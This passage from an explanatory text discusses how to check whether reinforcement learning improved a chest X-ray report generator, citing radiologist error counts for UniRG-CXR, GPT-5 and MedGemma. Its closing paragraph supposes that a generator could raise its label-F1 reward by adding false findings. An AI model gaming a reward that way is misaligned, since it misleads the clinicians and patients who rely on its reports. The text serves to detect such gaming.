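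Radiologists should then read a sample of the reports. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists assessed reports from UniRG-CXR, a generator whose reward includes a CheXbert similarity score. The radiologists found an average of 2.49 errors per report, compared with 2.58 for GPT-5 and 3.33 for MedGemma. UniRG-CXR's reports also had fewer clinically significant false findings than GPT-5's (0.29 against 0.49) and slightly fewer significant omissions (0.88 against 0.98). This is encouraging, but the radiologists didn't assess reports the generator wrote before reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

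Liu and colleagues also trained without a reward for making fewer errors. The number of errors, as counted by a language model, then fluctuated without consistently improving, and it fell steadily only when they added that count to the reward. Higher similarity to the reference, including CheXbert similarity, was apparently not enough to reduce errors consistently.

Radiologists can test directly whether training improved the reports by counting errors in reports from before and after training, with the same blinded procedure used to compare any two generators. Reading some of the reports whose label F1 rose most also helps. The reward worked as intended if the new version correctly adds findings that the old one missed, such as a small effusion, but the higher score is misleading if most of the added findings are false.
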